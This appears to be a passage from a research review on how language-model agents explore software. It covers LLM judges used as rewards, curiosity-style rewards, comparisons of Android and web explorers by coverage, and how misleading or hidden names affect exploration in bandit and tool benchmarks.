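A program that scores with fixed rules can reject correct answers. The rules supplied with the web benchmarks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. On one question, they required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

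Programs score tasks more accurately when they can inspect the software directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read each application's exact state agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge model agreed on 95. But someone has to prepare such a check for each task, which is difficult when an exploring agent invents the tasks itself. *Davinci-Tool* avoids the need for these checks by comparing the software's final state in two runs.

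The human labels aren't fully reliable either. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 of the runs that AgentRewardBench counted as successes and found that eight had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured in a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured in a phone screenshot. AgentRewardBench scored a judge as correct when it accepted a run like this, so the judges' true precision may be lower than reported.

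More recent judges are better, though their accuracy still varies. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 phone trajectories. The judges agreed with people on 76% to 91% of the trajectories. The most accurate was a simple method that gave Gemini 3 Flash the instruction, the actions and up to 48 screenshots. With only the last screenshot, this method was 2.4 to 7.0 points less accurate, depending on the model. BAGEL's judge was similarly limited on web tasks because it received only the first and last pages.

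*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested four judges on 100 trajectories from agents that call tools. People had marked 56 of the trajectories as failures, and the strictest judge accepted two of those.

Wang and colleagues also tested what a judge's mistakes do to an agent that learns from its verdicts. They trained the same small phone agent four times, each time with a different source of reward. The table shows the share of easy tasks that the agent completed at its best point in training:

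| Source of reward | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Agent's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 94.6 | 98.6 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 86.9 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 93.7 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8 | 80.2 | 39.9 |

A more accurate judge produced a better agent. The last two judges were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures, and the agent trained with it did slightly better. This is only weak evidence that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections, because the two agents did equally well on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

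Researchers can reduce false acceptances by combining judges. When Wang and colleagues required three of the six methods to accept a run, precision was 90.0% and recall was 93.3%. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

Judges based on GPT-5-mini sometimes rejected successful runs because the success took an unfamiliar form. If this happens often, a strict filter is particularly bad for exploration, because it would discard unusual discoveries and keep familiar ones.

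A single verdict also doesn't show whether a failed run achieved part of its goal. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a judge reads each step and decides which subgoals the agent was pursuing, whether each was possible at that point, and whether the agent made progress. These judgments could help researchers keep the useful part of a failed run, as NNetNav does by checking a run every few actions.

### Novelty, surprise and learning progress

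An agent can also earn credit for what it learns, whether or not it completes a task. Reinforcement-learning researchers have tried several rewards of this kind. The simplest is a novelty reward, which shrinks each time the agent returns to the same state. It might be 1/√N on the N-th visit, for example.

Another reward is the agent's prediction error. The agent predicts what an action will do and gets a larger reward when it is wrong, which leads it towards things it doesn't understand. But some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because an agent rewarded for surprise could spend all its time watching static on a television. On a website, a panel of constantly changing adverts could have the same effect.

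A learning-progress reward avoids this by paying for the reduction in error:

r = error before − error after.

Suppose an agent's error in predicting an advert is 0.9 both before and after watching it. A prediction-error reward stays at 0.9, but a learning-progress reward is zero because the error hasn't fallen. If the agent's error in predicting what a new menu does falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the learning-progress reward is 0.5, then drops to zero once the agent understands the menu.

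### Is varied behaviour curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that most language-model agents lack this kind of learning and that current agents "explore stochastically". Raising the temperature or trying many plans makes an agent's behaviour more varied, but it doesn't update the model's weights or select actions for what the agent would learn from them.

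The paper compares two agents studying a new material. One lists varied hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show under each one, and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. Both run varied experiments, but only the second chooses them based on what it expects to learn.

Amayuelas and colleagues set out five conditions for calling an agent curious. They propose tests for four of them, which work even if researchers can't see how the agent makes its predictions:

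| Condition | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Its predictions improve during the run because of what it observes | Check that its error on new cases falls more than that of an agent that didn't see the observations |
| It chooses actions for what they will teach it | Offer equally useful actions and see whether it prefers the more informative one |
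| It keeps the improvement beyond its context window | Clear the context but not its saved memory, and test its predictions again |
| It decides for itself what to investigate | None |

The context window is the text a model can read at one time. The fifth condition applies only to open-ended work, where nobody has told the agent what to study.

The test for the second condition provides a fourth way to score exploration. If E is the share of wrong predictions, the score is

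(E_before − E_after) for the explorer − (E_before − E_after) for the control agent.

Suppose two agents each predict the results of 50 unfamiliar clicks and get 20 wrong. One then explores the software and gets eight wrong on a second attempt, while the other gets 18 wrong without exploring. The first improved by 24 percentage points and the second by four, so exploring accounts for 20 points. Subtracting the second agent's improvement excludes what the model already knew from training. The score doesn't measure usefulness, because an agent could improve it by learning to predict the results of clicks on settings pages that no user needs.

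A language model's predictions often improve as its context fills with observations, even though its weights don't change. This is a strong objection to the claim that current agents don't learn from exploring. For example, after an agent sees that the "Go" button opens a calendar, it can correctly predict what the button will do next time. Some researchers describe this in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model updates its probabilities as evidence arrives.

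Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet their first two conditions, but argue that it doesn't meet the other two by itself. The agent still chooses actions to complete its task, not to improve its predictions, and it loses what it learned when the observations leave the context window. They don't rule out that an agent could meet all four conditions by combining in-context learning with a way of choosing informative actions and a lasting memory.

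They cite WorldLLM as a system that meets the first four conditions without changing a model's weights. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation, and chooses actions using rewards based on its predictions. In that system, prediction error worked better as a reward than learning progress, which was hard to estimate.

The dynamics-grounding method of Chen and colleagues comes close to meeting the same standard, since its agent turns what it observes into rules for later tasks. But the agent explores by following goals that a model wrote in advance, so it may not choose the actions that would correct its worst predictions.

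## Does guided exploration find more than random or systematic exploration?

Most of the gains reported for exploring agents, including BAGEL's, are over agents that didn't explore. To measure what a model's guidance adds, researchers need to run guided, random and systematic explorers on the same software with the same budget. Research on testing Android apps provides the most direct comparisons. In these tests, the explorers that reached the most parts of the apps used a language model, but not to choose every action.

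### A model for every action

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Explorer*, ran six automatic explorers for two hours on each of 20 apps, including a calendar, a file manager and Google Mail. They measured activity coverage, the share of an app's activities that the explorer reached. An activity is a part of an Android app that provides a screen for one function, such as reading an email or changing the settings.

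Three of the explorers use no language model. Monkey sends random clicks, DroidBot follows a depth-first search, and Humanoid uses a neural network to produce human-like actions. GPTDroid asks a language model for each action. DroidAgent uses models to plan a task, choose the actions and decide whether the task is complete. The researchers' own tool, LLM-Explorer, picks untried actions at random and uses a model mainly to recognise which actions are alike.

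| Explorer | Activity coverage (%) | Seconds per action | Model cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Explorer | 64.6 | 5.19 | $0.11 |
| DroidAgent | 60.1 | 19.10 | $16.31 |
| Humanoid | 52.3 | 3.19 | None |
| DroidBot | 48.7 | 2.94 | None |
| Monkey | 31.2 | 0.79 | None |
| GPTDroid | 28.6 | 5.59 | $1.07 |

People reached 66.7%, counting every activity that at least one person found in each app.

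At first, coverage grew faster with DroidBot and Humanoid than with DroidAgent and GPTDroid. New activities are easy to find early in a run, so the number of actions matters more than their quality. At the average speeds in the table, DroidBot takes about 2,450 actions in two hours and DroidAgent about 380, so DroidAgent has to find about 6.5 times as many new activities per action to match DroidBot's coverage. Later, when new activities were harder to find, DroidAgent overtook DroidBot and Humanoid.

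GPTDroid took about as long per action as LLM-Explorer, so speed doesn't explain its low score. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model asked to choose every action tends to favor an app's main functions and neglect unusual ones. DroidAgent's progress slowed near the end of its runs, and they suggest that the model became less useful once mostly obscure activities remained. GPTDroid's score may also understate the original tool's performance. The original code wasn't fully usable, so the researchers ran a version that DroidAgent's developers had rebuilt with a different way of selecting actions.

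LLM-Explorer builds a map of the app while exploring it. It treats two screens as the same if they have the same set of controls, ignoring changeable details such as text and scroll position. When it reaches a new kind of screen, a model groups the controls that do the same thing. On a calculator, the number keys form one group and the arithmetic symbols another, so the explorer needs to try only one key from each. It then picks at random from the untried groups on the current screen. If none remain, it picks an untried group elsewhere in the app and follows the shortest known route there. The model also fills in text boxes, for instance with a name and a matching email address for a new contact. LLM-Explorer makes about 157 calls to the model per app, or roughly one for every nine actions, compared with about 2,900 calls for DroidAgent.

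LLM-Explorer can miss part of an app when the model groups items wrongly. On one "About" page, the model grouped "Privacy policy" with "Third-party licenses", so LLM-Explorer tried only the first and never reached the licences screen. But by exploring thoroughly, it found functions that people missed. In the file manager, people tried to share a folder, which doesn't bring up a "Save as" option, while LLM-Explorer selected a file and found the option.

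LLM-Explorer was clearly cheaper than DroidAgent, but its lead in coverage is less certain. The two tied on nine of the 20 apps, and DroidAgent had higher coverage on three. More than half of LLM-Explorer's average lead of 4.5 points comes from the file manager, where it reached 73% of the activities and DroidAgent reached 27%.

### Random clicks until progress stops

Random clicking is fast, but it gets stuck. In *Improving Random Testing via LLM-powered UI Tarpit Escaping for Mobile Apps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran random clicks on 12 Android apps and found that most runs spent nearly half their time in "tarpits", series of screens that looked almost the same. In a chess app, tarpits took up 85% of the time.

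A page in the podcast app AntennaPod shows how this happens. It offers 70 possible actions, and only two of them, "Subscribe" and "Back", leave the page. The probability that eight random actions all stay on the page is

(68/70)⁸ ≈ 0.79.

In Xu and colleagues' method, a program clicks at random until eight screens in a row look alike. It then sends a language model a list of the visible controls and any actions that have failed to leave the screen, and asks for an action that would lead to a different one. Once the screen changes, the program resumes random clicking. It saves each action that worked. If it gets stuck on the same screen again, it reuses a saved action 80% of the time and asks the model the other 20%.

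The researchers added this method to two random explorers: Monkey\*, a version of Monkey that clicks only on real controls, and a version of DroidBot that chooses actions at random. They ran each explorer five times on every app, for three hours each time, and measured line coverage, the share of the app's lines of code that ran.

| Explorer | How it explores | Line coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HybridMonkey | Monkey\*, with a model when stuck | 43.1 |
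| HybridDroidbot | Random DroidBot, with a model when stuck | 40.3 |
| Monkey\* | Random choice of real controls | 36.5 |
| Fastbot | Reinforcement learning | 34.0 |
| LLMDroid | Existing explorer, redirected by a model | 33.9 |
| Random DroidBot | Random choice of real controls | 32.1 |
| Monkey | Random clicks anywhere | 29.9 |
| Aurora | Eight fixed rules for escaping tarpits | 24.1 |
| GPTDroid | A model for every action | 16.9 |

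The four general-purpose explorers without a language model (Monkey\*, Fastbot, random DroidBot and Monkey) covered between 29.9% and 36.5%. The fairest test of the model's contribution is to compare each hybrid with the random explorer inside it. Adding the model raised coverage from 36.5% to 43.1% for Monkey\* and from 32.1% to 40.3% for random DroidBot. Restricting Monkey's clicks to real controls, which doesn't require a model, had already raised its coverage by 6.6 points, as much as the model then added to Monkey\*.

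Much of the benefit came from reusing the model's earlier answers. In a separate comparison, HybridMonkey covered 42.3% of lines with the full method, 37.7% when it couldn't reuse the ways of getting unstuck that the model had already found, and 36.8% without the model. Calling the model again each time the program got stuck therefore added less than one percentage point over not using it, perhaps because the calls took time that could have gone to random clicks.

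The timing of the calls mattered too. HybridMonkey covered 29.3% of the code's branches (the alternative paths a program can take at each decision) when the limit was eight similar screens, and 26.1% when it was ten. With a limit of five, it covered 23.0%, less than the 24.8% that Monkey\* covered without a model.

LLMDroid also calls a model when progress stalls, but it covered less code than Monkey\*. Xu and colleagues explain that LLMDroid then moves to a different part of the app, although many crashes lie deeper in the part it just left. HybridMonkey found 24 distinct crashes, Monkey\* found 15, LLMDroid found one and GPTDroid found none.

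Finding one of the AntennaPod crashes took both random clicks and the model's guidance. The crash happens when someone starts selecting several items, opens a podcast's page, subscribes and then goes back. Random clicks reached the selection mode, which the model tended to neglect, but then got stuck on the podcast's page, which has 70 possible actions. The model chose "Subscribe" there. On the next page, which has 80 possible actions, a random click on "Back" crashed the app. Random clicks alone would have a 1 in 5,600 (70 × 80) chance of making those last two choices in order.

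The method helped less in WeChat, a messaging app with 1,988 activities, where HybridMonkey reached 122 and Monkey\* 116. The model's suggestions led out of only 73% of the tarpits that the researchers checked by hand. Most failures happened because the app's controls had missing or incomplete text descriptions, which gave the model little information. GPTDroid's 16.9% also comes from a rebuilt version, this one by Xu and colleagues, so neither of its low scores measures the original tool's performance.

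### A model that sorts each screen

In *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SAGE, which uses a model to divide a screen into navigation, functions, repetitive content and distractions, and to decide how much to explore each. The explorer directs most of its actions at navigation and functions and none at advertisements. On a page full of videos, it opens only two, because the others would lead to similar screens.

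SAGE also has to recognise when it has returned to a screen whose content has changed. It first compares the positions of the controls in the two screens' underlying structure:

overlap = positions found on both screens / positions found on either screen.

If two screens each have 40 such positions and share 36, the overlap is 36/44, or about 0.82. SAGE merges the screens only if the overlap is high enough and a model that compares the images also classifies them as the same. After each action, the explorer goes back to the previous screen. If it lands somewhere unexpected, it adds the new connection to its map and replays a known route to the intended screen.

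Han and colleagues compared SAGE with four other explorers on 20 popular Chinese apps, including shopping, travel and video apps. The table shows the average number of different screens and activities that each reached in 600 actions:

| Explorer | Screens | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 148.1 | 28.6 |
| LLM-Explorer | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid | 43.6 | 13.3 |
| DroidBot | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| DroidAgent | 19.1 | 7.9 |

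Here LLM-Explorer and DroidAgent reached fewer activities than Humanoid and DroidBot, the reverse of their order in Zhao and colleagues' test. Han and colleagues gave every explorer that needs a model the same recent one, Qwen3-VL-Plus, so an outdated model can't explain the reversal. One activity can contain many screens, which may partly explain it. In the travel app Ctrip, all 60 screens LLM-Explorer found belonged to a single activity, while SAGE found 219 screens in 19 activities. On five of the 20 apps, another explorer reached more activities than SAGE.

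Counting actions instead of minutes also removes a fast explorer's main advantage. More time might not have helped much, though, since Humanoid, DroidBot and DroidAgent all levelled off below 55 screens. LLM-Explorer kept finding new screens and reached 101 after about 1,500 actions. The comparison doesn't show how much of SAGE's lead comes from sorting the screen and how much from merging screens or finding its way back.

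Finding many screens is useful only if they include the ones that people need. To check whether explorers find those screens, Han and colleagues divided 289 tasks from three phone benchmarks into 428 subtasks, each tied to one screen that an agent has to visit. With the same budget for each app, SAGE reached 74.1% of those screens and LLM-Explorer reached 57.2%. SAGE led on all three benchmarks, by between 9 and 24 percentage points. An explorer has to reach a screen to record how to do the task there, though reaching it doesn't mean that an agent can complete the task.

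### Traversal without a guide

SAGE and LLM-Explorer both keep track of what they have tried, so some of their success may come from record-keeping rather than from the model. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) explores websites using only fixed rules. It starts at the homepage, clicks every new control in order and continues depth-first through the pages it finds. In a list or table, it explores only one item. If a page with a list has the same structure as one it has already explored, it records the page and moves on. It also skips login links and any button that might change the site, such as "Submit", "Save" or "Delete".

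On WebArena's sites, the program goes no further than two clicks from the homepage and stops after 500 pages or 12 hours. A language model summarises the pages but doesn't influence which controls the program clicks. When given a task, the agent can use the saved pages as bookmarks and see what each menu contains without opening it.

With GLM-4-32B, a model anyone can download, the agent completed 56.3% of WebArena's 812 tasks. Exploration contributed only a small part of this. On a subset of 165 tasks, removing everything the agent had saved from exploration lowered its success rate from 58.8% to 51.2%, though the separate results for the five sites imply 52.1%, a loss of 11 tasks. Removing the agent's method of reading a page section by section lowered the success rate by 17.6 points. The saved pages helped most on the shop and on GitLab and made no difference on Reddit. On the map site,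 the agent completed one fewer task with them than without them.

*AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explores a site breadth-first, finishing the pages near the homepage before going deeper, but lets a model decide what is worth exploring. On each page, GPT-4.1 lists the simple tasks a user could do there and leaves out those it has seen elsewhere. It also separates fixed features, such as a search box, from changing content, such as links to individual forums. The program tries all the fixed features but at most a few of the changing links. If a click opens a menu, the model lists the new options, and the program explores those too.

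The researchers compared this with methods that explore by random walk or invent tasks from the homepage. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the demonstrations from each method and tested it on 194 WebArena tasks:

| Training data | How the method explores | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSurfer | Breadth-first | 24.2 |
| SynthAgent | Random walk | 19.6 |
| OS-Genesis | Random walk | 13.4 |
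| None | | 9.4 |
| Explorer | Tasks proposed from the homepage | 4.6 |

AutoSurfer led SynthAgent by nine tasks. Its tasks were also slightly more varied, with a diversity score of 0.777 compared with 0.746 for both random-walk methods. But the methods differ in more than the order of exploration. AutoSurfer also records the whole route to each discovery and gives it to an agent, which repeats the task more cleanly. A model trained on these cleaner runs solved nine of the 26 Reddit tasks, compared with three for a model trained on the original exploration runs.

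Neither project shows whether systematic traversal finds more than guided exploration. Hwang and colleagues didn't give their agent a map from a guided explorer, and Faisal and colleagues measured success and variety but not how much of each site AutoSurfer reached. The two WebArena scores aren't comparable, because WebChallenger uses a larger model and a more elaborate agent, and AutoSurfer was tested on only some of the tasks. But WebChallenger does show that a map made without a model's guidance can help an agent.

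### When to ask the model

The Android comparisons suggest that it is better to consult a model about each new kind of screen, or when random clicks have stalled, than to ask it to choose every action. An answer about a screen can guide many later clicks, and a saved way out of a stall can be reused, but advice about a single click is useful only once. Choosing actions randomly or systematically between consultations also reaches the unusual functions that models tend to neglect.

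Guided exploration doesn't need an especially strong model. Replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered HybridMonkey's line coverage from 42.3% to 41.7%, and LLM-Explorer did only slightly better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. But a faster or cheaper model would weaken the case against querying a model at every step, since much of that case depends on the time and money each call takes.

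Frequent guidance is more valuable when an explorer has to do something meaningful, such as creating a project on the new GitLab site that Nica and colleagues tested, before there is much to find. Choosing each action with a model also helps when the explorer has a particular goal, as in the cooking game that Lu and colleagues used, where random actions never succeeded.

The studies behind these conclusions mostly compare the researchers' own tools with other people's, and they measure budgets differently. Zhao and colleagues counted hours and Han and colleagues counted actions, but neither budget reflects the cost of model calls. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists open problems in the field that include making benchmarks comparable and accounting honestly for the cost of checking an agent's work.

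### How long the findings last

An update to the software can make an agent's findings wrong, whichever way the agent explores. Han and colleagues compared the steps needed for 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps. Only 44% of the tasks still had the same steps. In the others, the update had added or removed a step, moved the starting point, renamed a control or introduced a distracting detour. When the researchers gave three trained agents routes that had been correct in the old version, all three did noticeably worse in the new one.

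SAGE therefore trains agents to judge a saved route before using it. It takes routes found during exploration and deliberately damages some of them by deleting steps, inserting irrelevant ones, replacing the ending or substituting a route to a different goal. Before each action, the agent must state whether it will follow the route, use part of it or ignore it.

In tests of single actions with the model Qwen3-VL-8B, a correct route raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained agent by 13.1 points, but a route with a wrong ending lowered it by 3.7. With SAGE's training, a correct route raised accuracy by 20.4 points, and a route with a wrong ending still raised it by 8.2. The benefit was less reliable over whole tasks. Averaged over correct and damaged routes, a smaller model with SAGE's training gained 7.7 points on one phone benchmark and 0.3 on another, and lost 2.6 on a third. With ordinary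 training, it lost points on all three.

The agents were also better at recognising a good route than a partly outdated one. On real app updates, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 91% for routes they should follow and 59% for routes that were only partly correct.

Exploring an app again after each update avoids relying on old routes, but this is practical only if the explorer is cheap. At the prices Zhao and colleagues paid, exploring their 20 apps again would cost about $2 with LLM-Explorer and $326 with DroidAgent.

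## When does prior knowledge mislead an exploring agent?

A language model applies much of its prior knowledge through names, such as "Forward" on a button in an email program. This can fail if a name is wrong or uninformative, or if the software contains something useful that the model wasn't looking for. Researchers have tested each case, mostly in small environments where they control what the names mean.

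### Misleading names

The standard problem for studying exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms. Each arm has its own average payout, which the agent can learn only by trying it. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave the arms names and tested whether the names changed how language models explored.

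Researchers score a bandit agent by its regret, the amount it loses by not choosing the best arm every time. Austin and colleagues divide this by the largest possible loss, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score:

regret = Σₜ (μ_best − μ_chosen) / Σₜ (μ_best − μ_worst)

Here, μ is an arm's average reward, and the sums run over all turns. In the main test, three arms gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points, and the agent had ten turns. Choosing the worst arm every time loses 10 × 50 = 500 points. An agent that tries each arm once and then stays with the best loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points, so its regret is 75/500 = 0.15. The classical algorithm UCB1 also scored 0.15. It learns only from the rewards, and favours arms that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried.

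The researchers used several kinds of name. Rank labels called the arms "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". Other labels were positive, neutral and negative adjectives, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful", or random characters, such as "f4tjo5". In the helpful version, the best-sounding name belonged to the best arm. In the misleading version, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst arms. The table shows regret when the prompt described the task as a bandit problem:

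| Labels | Qwen3-32B, helpful | Qwen3-32B, swapped | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, helpful | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Adjectives | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Random characters | 0.16 | – | 0.15 | – |

With helpful rank labels, Qwen3-32B chose "Highest Reward" on every turn. It beat UCB1 because it spent no turns on the other arms. With the labels swapped, it still mostly chose "Highest Reward" and missed most of the available reward, trying an average of 1.7 of the three arms. With random characters as labels, it tried all three and did about as well as UCB1.

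It is reasonable to choose "Highest Reward" first, but a mistake to keep choosing it without checking the alternatives. The agent can't tell from a payout of 25 alone that the label is wrong, because it has nothing to compare it with. In another version, the researchers subtracted 100 from each payout, giving −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the arms stayed the same, so an agent that only compared payouts would explore in the same way. But Qwen3-32B's regret with swapped rank labels fell from 0.79 to 0.17. Austin and colleagues think models treat a positive number as a good result and a negative one as a bad result, because rewards usually follow that convention in their training text.

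An exploring agent may treat a success message in the same way. Each of BAGEL's December flight bookings could succeed without giving the model any reason to try another month.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite usually tried every arm, so misleading names harmed it less. But it could write reasoning of any length before each choice, while the researchers limited Qwen3-32B to 150 tokens. The difference may come from the extra reasoning rather than from a better model.

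Gemini also did badly when the names agreed with what it knew about the world. In one scenario, it had to recommend clothes to a user, and the prompt described the climate. Its regret was 0.07 when warm clothes paid best in the cold and light clothes in the heat, and 0.56 when the researchers reversed this. In one cold-climate run, a flannel shirt paid 25, a T-shirt paid 50, and a tank top would have paid 75. Gemini wrote that the tank top was a "poor candidate for exploration" and never tried it. It returned to the flannel shirt even after seeing the low payout, reasoning that the shirt suited the climate and that its true average payout might be higher.

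Names don't explain every failure to explore. A third model, OLMo-3.1-32B, tried an average of only 1.2 of the three arms in the clothing scenario even when the arms' names were random characters. The smaller Qwen3-8B also explored little, regardless of the names. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the large differences in the table are more reliable than the small ones.

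### Warning the model

Warning a model in the prompt that names might be misleading can lower its regret. Austin and colleagues tested this warning alone and with an added instruction to explore. In the bandit scenario with swapped rank labels, the warning lowered Qwen3-32B's regret from 0.79 to 0.47, and adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.25. In the clothing scenario, the warning alone lowered Gemini's regret from 0.56 to 0.18.

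The warning sometimes made the model's choices worse. When Qwen3-32B chose between fields with swapped names like "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", the warning raised its regret from 0.28 to 0.45. Even when the names were right, as with helpful rank labels, the warning and instruction together raised its regret from 0.00 to about 0.17.

Whether to use the warning and instruction therefore depends on how often the names are wrong. If a share *q* of programs had swapped labels, Qwen3-32B's average regret would be 0.79*q* without them and 0.165(1 − *q*) + 0.245*q* with them. They would therefore reduce average regret if *q* were above about 0.23. That threshold applies only to ten-turn runs. In longer runs, an agent has more turns to make up for the regret from trying each arm, so checking is worthwhile even if misleading names are rarer.

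Most software has fairly accurate names, which makes a language model's prior knowledge useful but also makes overreliance on it hard to detect. Austin and colleagues point out that if researchers test an agent only where the names are accurate, they can't tell how much of its success comes from the names and how much from learning. The agent could then score well on the tests but fail in a program with misleading names.

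### Names without information

*OpaqueToolsBench* replaced function names with labels like "function_1". *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) also hides the names of a tool's arguments and outputs, and replaces the words for success and failure with random codes. Its simulated computer system has 28 tools for jobs such as listing files and testing network connections. A tool might appear as "fn_3d8a", with an argument called "arg_0". If the agent calls a tool with the wrong arguments, the error message shows how many the tool needs and whether each is text or a number, but not what they mean.

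The tasks are in plain English. In one, the agent needs a passcode. It tries a tool that it thinks reads files, gets an error and tries another. From the second tool, it learns that the passcode is in an environment variable, a named setting stored by the system. It then finds a third tool that reads such variables. If a later task needs the same tool, the agent can use what it has learned.

An episode consists of five tasks, with up to 100 actions for each. Toh and colleagues ran 20 episodes per model in each condition and counted the share in which the model completed all five tasks. Besides hiding the names, they tested three other changes:

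- Identifier drift reassigns a quarter of the tools' names between tasks.
- Random failures make 15% of valid calls return a timeout message.
- Time limits give the agent ten actions to finish certain tasks after it starts them. If it runs out, the system resets and generates new values.

The table shows the share of episodes completed, first averaged over all 15 models and then for the best three:

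| Condition | All 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hidden names | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hidden names and drift | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hidden names and random failures | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Hidden names and time limits | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| All changes | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

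The average of 0.32 with hidden names combines very different results. Three models completed every episode, three completed about half, and nine completed a tenth or fewer. Some of the weaker models gave up early. GPT-5.4 ended every failed episode itself instead of running out of actions, so its low score reflects a lack of persistence as well as any difficulty in working out the tools. It behaved somewhat like the models that stopped exploring after Ye and colleagues trained them only on tasks.

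Even the best models needed far fewer actions when they could see real names. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an episode in about 25 actions with real names and 81 with hidden ones.

A failed call is harder to interpret when it could have several causes. The agent should repeat the call if tools only fail at random, but look for the tool under another name if names change. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 72% of the calls that timed out, while the small model GPT-OSS 20B never did, so it could abandon a correct idea about a tool. When names also changed, GPT-5.4 became less likely to return to a call that had timed out.

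### Recovering when names change

Identifier drift imitates a software update, like those that changed the steps for many tasks in Han and colleagues' apps. An agent could recover efficiently by using what it learned before the change. Suppose its notes list three tools:

| Name | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| fn_a | Reads files | Lists users |
| fn_b | Tests connections | Reads files |
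| fn_c | Lists users | Tests connections |

The agent wants to read a file, so it calls fn_a and gets a list of users. According to its notes, fn_c used to list users. Since fn_a now does that, fn_c must do something else, so the agent tries it next. fn_c now tests connections, which fn_b used to do, so the agent tries fn_b and finds the file reader. Toh and colleagues call this cycle tracing.

Each drift in their benchmark moves seven of the 28 names in one cycle, so tracing takes at most six extra calls. If a task needs four tools, the probability that at least one of them has moved is

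1 − C(21, 4)/C(28, 4) ≈ 0.71,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tools from *n*. The expected extra cost is 0.71 × 6 ≈ 4.25 actions per task. Trying the other names in random order would take about 14 extra calls to find a single tool.

The models mostly fell back on exhaustive search. After finding that a tool had moved, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried the next name in the cycle within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a random choice among the names it knew. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, slightly more often than the 10.6% expected by chance. Both still completed at least 90% of episodes with drift, because 100 actions are enough to search 28 tools. Exhaustive search would be much less practical in a program with thousands of functions.

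Toh and colleagues calculate that Gemini used 5.6 times as many extra actions on later tasks as tracing would have needed, and Claude used 7.5 times as many. These ratios include actions that the models would have used even without drift. Subtracting the actions they used on the same tasks with fixed names leaves about 19 extra actions per task for Gemini and 21 for Claude, or 4.4 and 4.8 times as many as tracing would have needed. The comparison also assumes that the agent identified every tool in the first task, but the models had successfully called only about 21 or 22 of the 28 by then. An agent can't trace the cycle and has to search when its notes don't include a tool's old name.

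More reasoning helped Claude complete tasks but didn't change its approach. Its completion rate with drift rose from 0.60 at the lowest reasoning setting to 1.00 at the highest because it wasted fewer calls on tools it had already examined. It followed the cycle about as often at both settings.

Weaker models sometimes kept using a tool name that no longer worked. Qwen 3.6 27B had used one tool to search for files, but after a change, calls to the same tool name kept returning empty results. It inferred that the file had an unusual name and repeatedly called the tool with different search patterns. An agent can therefore form a misleading prior during exploration, even if it began with no useful expectations about the tools.

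Saved notes helped in most cases. When Toh and colleagues let four models keep a record of tools and procedures, the models' average completion rate with all the changes rose by 0.09, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.20 to 0.50. But notes also become outdated, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 called old names slightly more often with notes than without.

### A test without instructions

ScrambleToolBench hides the tools' names but states each task in words. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, provides no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The games rely only on basic ideas that people already have, such as how objects can move or fit together, so knowledge of ordinary software is little help. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the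 games. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it uses.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By November, the best scores were at or near 100%, but they depended on how the test was set up.

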